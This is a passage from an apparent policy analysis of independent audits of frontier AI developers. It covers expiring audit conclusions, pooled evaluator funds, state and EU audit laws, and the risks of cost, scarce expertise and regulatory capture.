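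A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor. It also doesn't make two audits comparable, because a deeper audit may find more weaknesses in a company that hasn't changed. To track a trend, an auditor moving from level 1 to level 2 would have to repeat the level 1 tests.

The rules on independence become stricter at each level. Level 1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, and level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Level 3 is the first to require funding from someone other than the audited company, so developers could still pay for the audits that the paper recommends now.

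Brundage and colleagues say finding other ways to pay evaluators is urgent and the field should make progress by the end of 2026. The funding sources they list include regulators, business customers, an industry levy and insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk. They don't favor one because there is little evidence on how well each works.

They also criticise the confidential contracts that developers negotiate separately with each evaluator. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms, and some developers don't name the evaluators they used. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor, and would guarantee a minimum of access, independence and reporting. But Brundage and colleagues accept that the audit scope set in a contract may often have to stay private. If the audit report doesn't disclose the scope either, readers can't tell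 whether it has changed since the last audit.

Their most useful idea for comparing results over time is that an audit's conclusions should expire. The auditor would state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until someone reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as company governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor deployed models for changes in behaviour.

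If an auditor finds that a model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, that finding should lapse when the developer gives the model better hacking tools. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review. If the threshold is too low, a developer that updates its system every week will never have a valid audit. If it is too high, readers will rely on results that no longer apply.

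### A fund that companies must pay into

Kalkar and colleagues studied how to set up independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets specified requirements. They would require developers by law to pay into a pooled fund in advance. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. Koivula and Tlaie would instead give industry a say in running their fund.

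Compulsory payment matters because a company can stop paying into a voluntary fund after an unfavourable report. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board's first six years, but the board depends on Meta for further money. The American system for approving medicines is a better model. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the government's reviews of their products, but the regulator decides whether to approve them.

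Under the proposal, evaluators would bid for each job with a written plan covering the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would compare prices only among bids of sufficient quality. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement. Evaluators would receive payment at agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

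An evaluator that changed its plan would have to record and justify the change, and its report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones. This would make changes visible within one evaluation, but not between one evaluation and the next. The administrator could make those visible too by requiring each new plan to list its differences from the previous one.

Money alone can't secure access, so the proposal would also have an arbitrator make a binding decision if a developer refused to provide information. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

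Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. They work for organisations in this field, some of which might seek money from such a fund. That is a reason for someone else to write the fund's eligibility rules, though it doesn't weaken their arguments.

### What the law requires

Current law is much less demanding than these proposals:

| Law or agreement | Must developers have an outside assessment? | Independence | Repetition |
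|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Only if they sign the Code | Independent evaluators, if the developer can find qualified ones | Includes evaluation after release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must, from 2028 | "Financially independent" auditors | Annual audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A condition of state designation under SB 813 | None required |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | A pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator | No enforceable schedule |

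Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, and those that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Many had signed by January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is understandable while there are so few, but it weakens the requirement to use one most in the areas where expertise is scarcest.

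Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no authority to approve them.

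Illinois requires the developer to retain an auditor who is "financially independent" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If that term allows an ordinary audit fee and rules out only other financial ties, developers will still pay their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

An annual audit also doesn't guarantee that anyone repeats the same tests. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. A developer could remove a difficult test from its framework and still pass the next audit by following the new version. An auditor could reveal this by comparing the two frameworks and listing every test the developer dropped.

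California regulates the evaluators. Under SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, an organisation can earn a state designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined a covered audit as a check against state law or an "advanced safety standard". If the final law works similarly, the designation could become valuable once such a standard exists and customers ask for it.

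Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a friendly evaluator, or none, breaks no law. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

The largest gap in the rules is the lack of a duty to disclose changes in test methods. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American laws lists no such duty. Illinois requires a report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and the EU Code has criteria for deciding whether a model is "similarly safe" to another, but both rules concern changes to the model rather than to the test. Illinois could cover undisclosed test changes by requiring every developer to promise in its framework to disclose them, because auditors could then check whether the developer had kept the promise.

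Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot in which companies that pass an independent check can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to take part. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Twice-yearly assessments would provide more chances to repeat a test, but also to change it.

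### Cost, scarce expertise and capture

Cost is a weak objection to basic audits of the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold. A $10 million contribution to the Assessment Fund would pay for about ten such audits. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies might not launch a product if they had to pay for an audit first. The rules therefore need a threshold that exempts most of them.

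Expert evaluators are hard to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Stricter independence rules would reduce the number further, because many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one.

Their compromise is to bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, while letting others with declared conflicts help. For example, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. This would keep scarce knowledge available, but the subcontractor might do most of the work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would at least make them responsible for the result.

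If Illinois's mandate arrives before there are enough auditors, developers may buy cheap audits that satisfy the law and find very little. As Gujarat shows, an audit that costs less than the necessary measurements is a warning sign. Regulators could collect the price, staff days and computing power used for each AI audit, and investigate audits that seem too cheap.

The remaining danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Under a pooled fund, developers no longer pay their evaluators directly, but friendships, shared assumptions and hopes of future jobs still connect the two groups. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers may think about AI's risks so similarly that they overlook the same problems. The fund's staff would probably come from the same small field. A company that helped write the eligibility rules could also shape the list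 of candidates, even if it did not choose its evaluator.

Moving the fund into government would reduce the industry's influence but expose the fund to political pressure, budget cuts and limits on salaries. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, with government approval of its standards. The United States created a similar body for financial auditors after Enron, but Brundage and colleagues note that the profession has still struggled with conflicts of interest. An AI version would be more credible if a separate organisation, with its own budget and right of access, repeated a random sample of the audits and published any disagreements.
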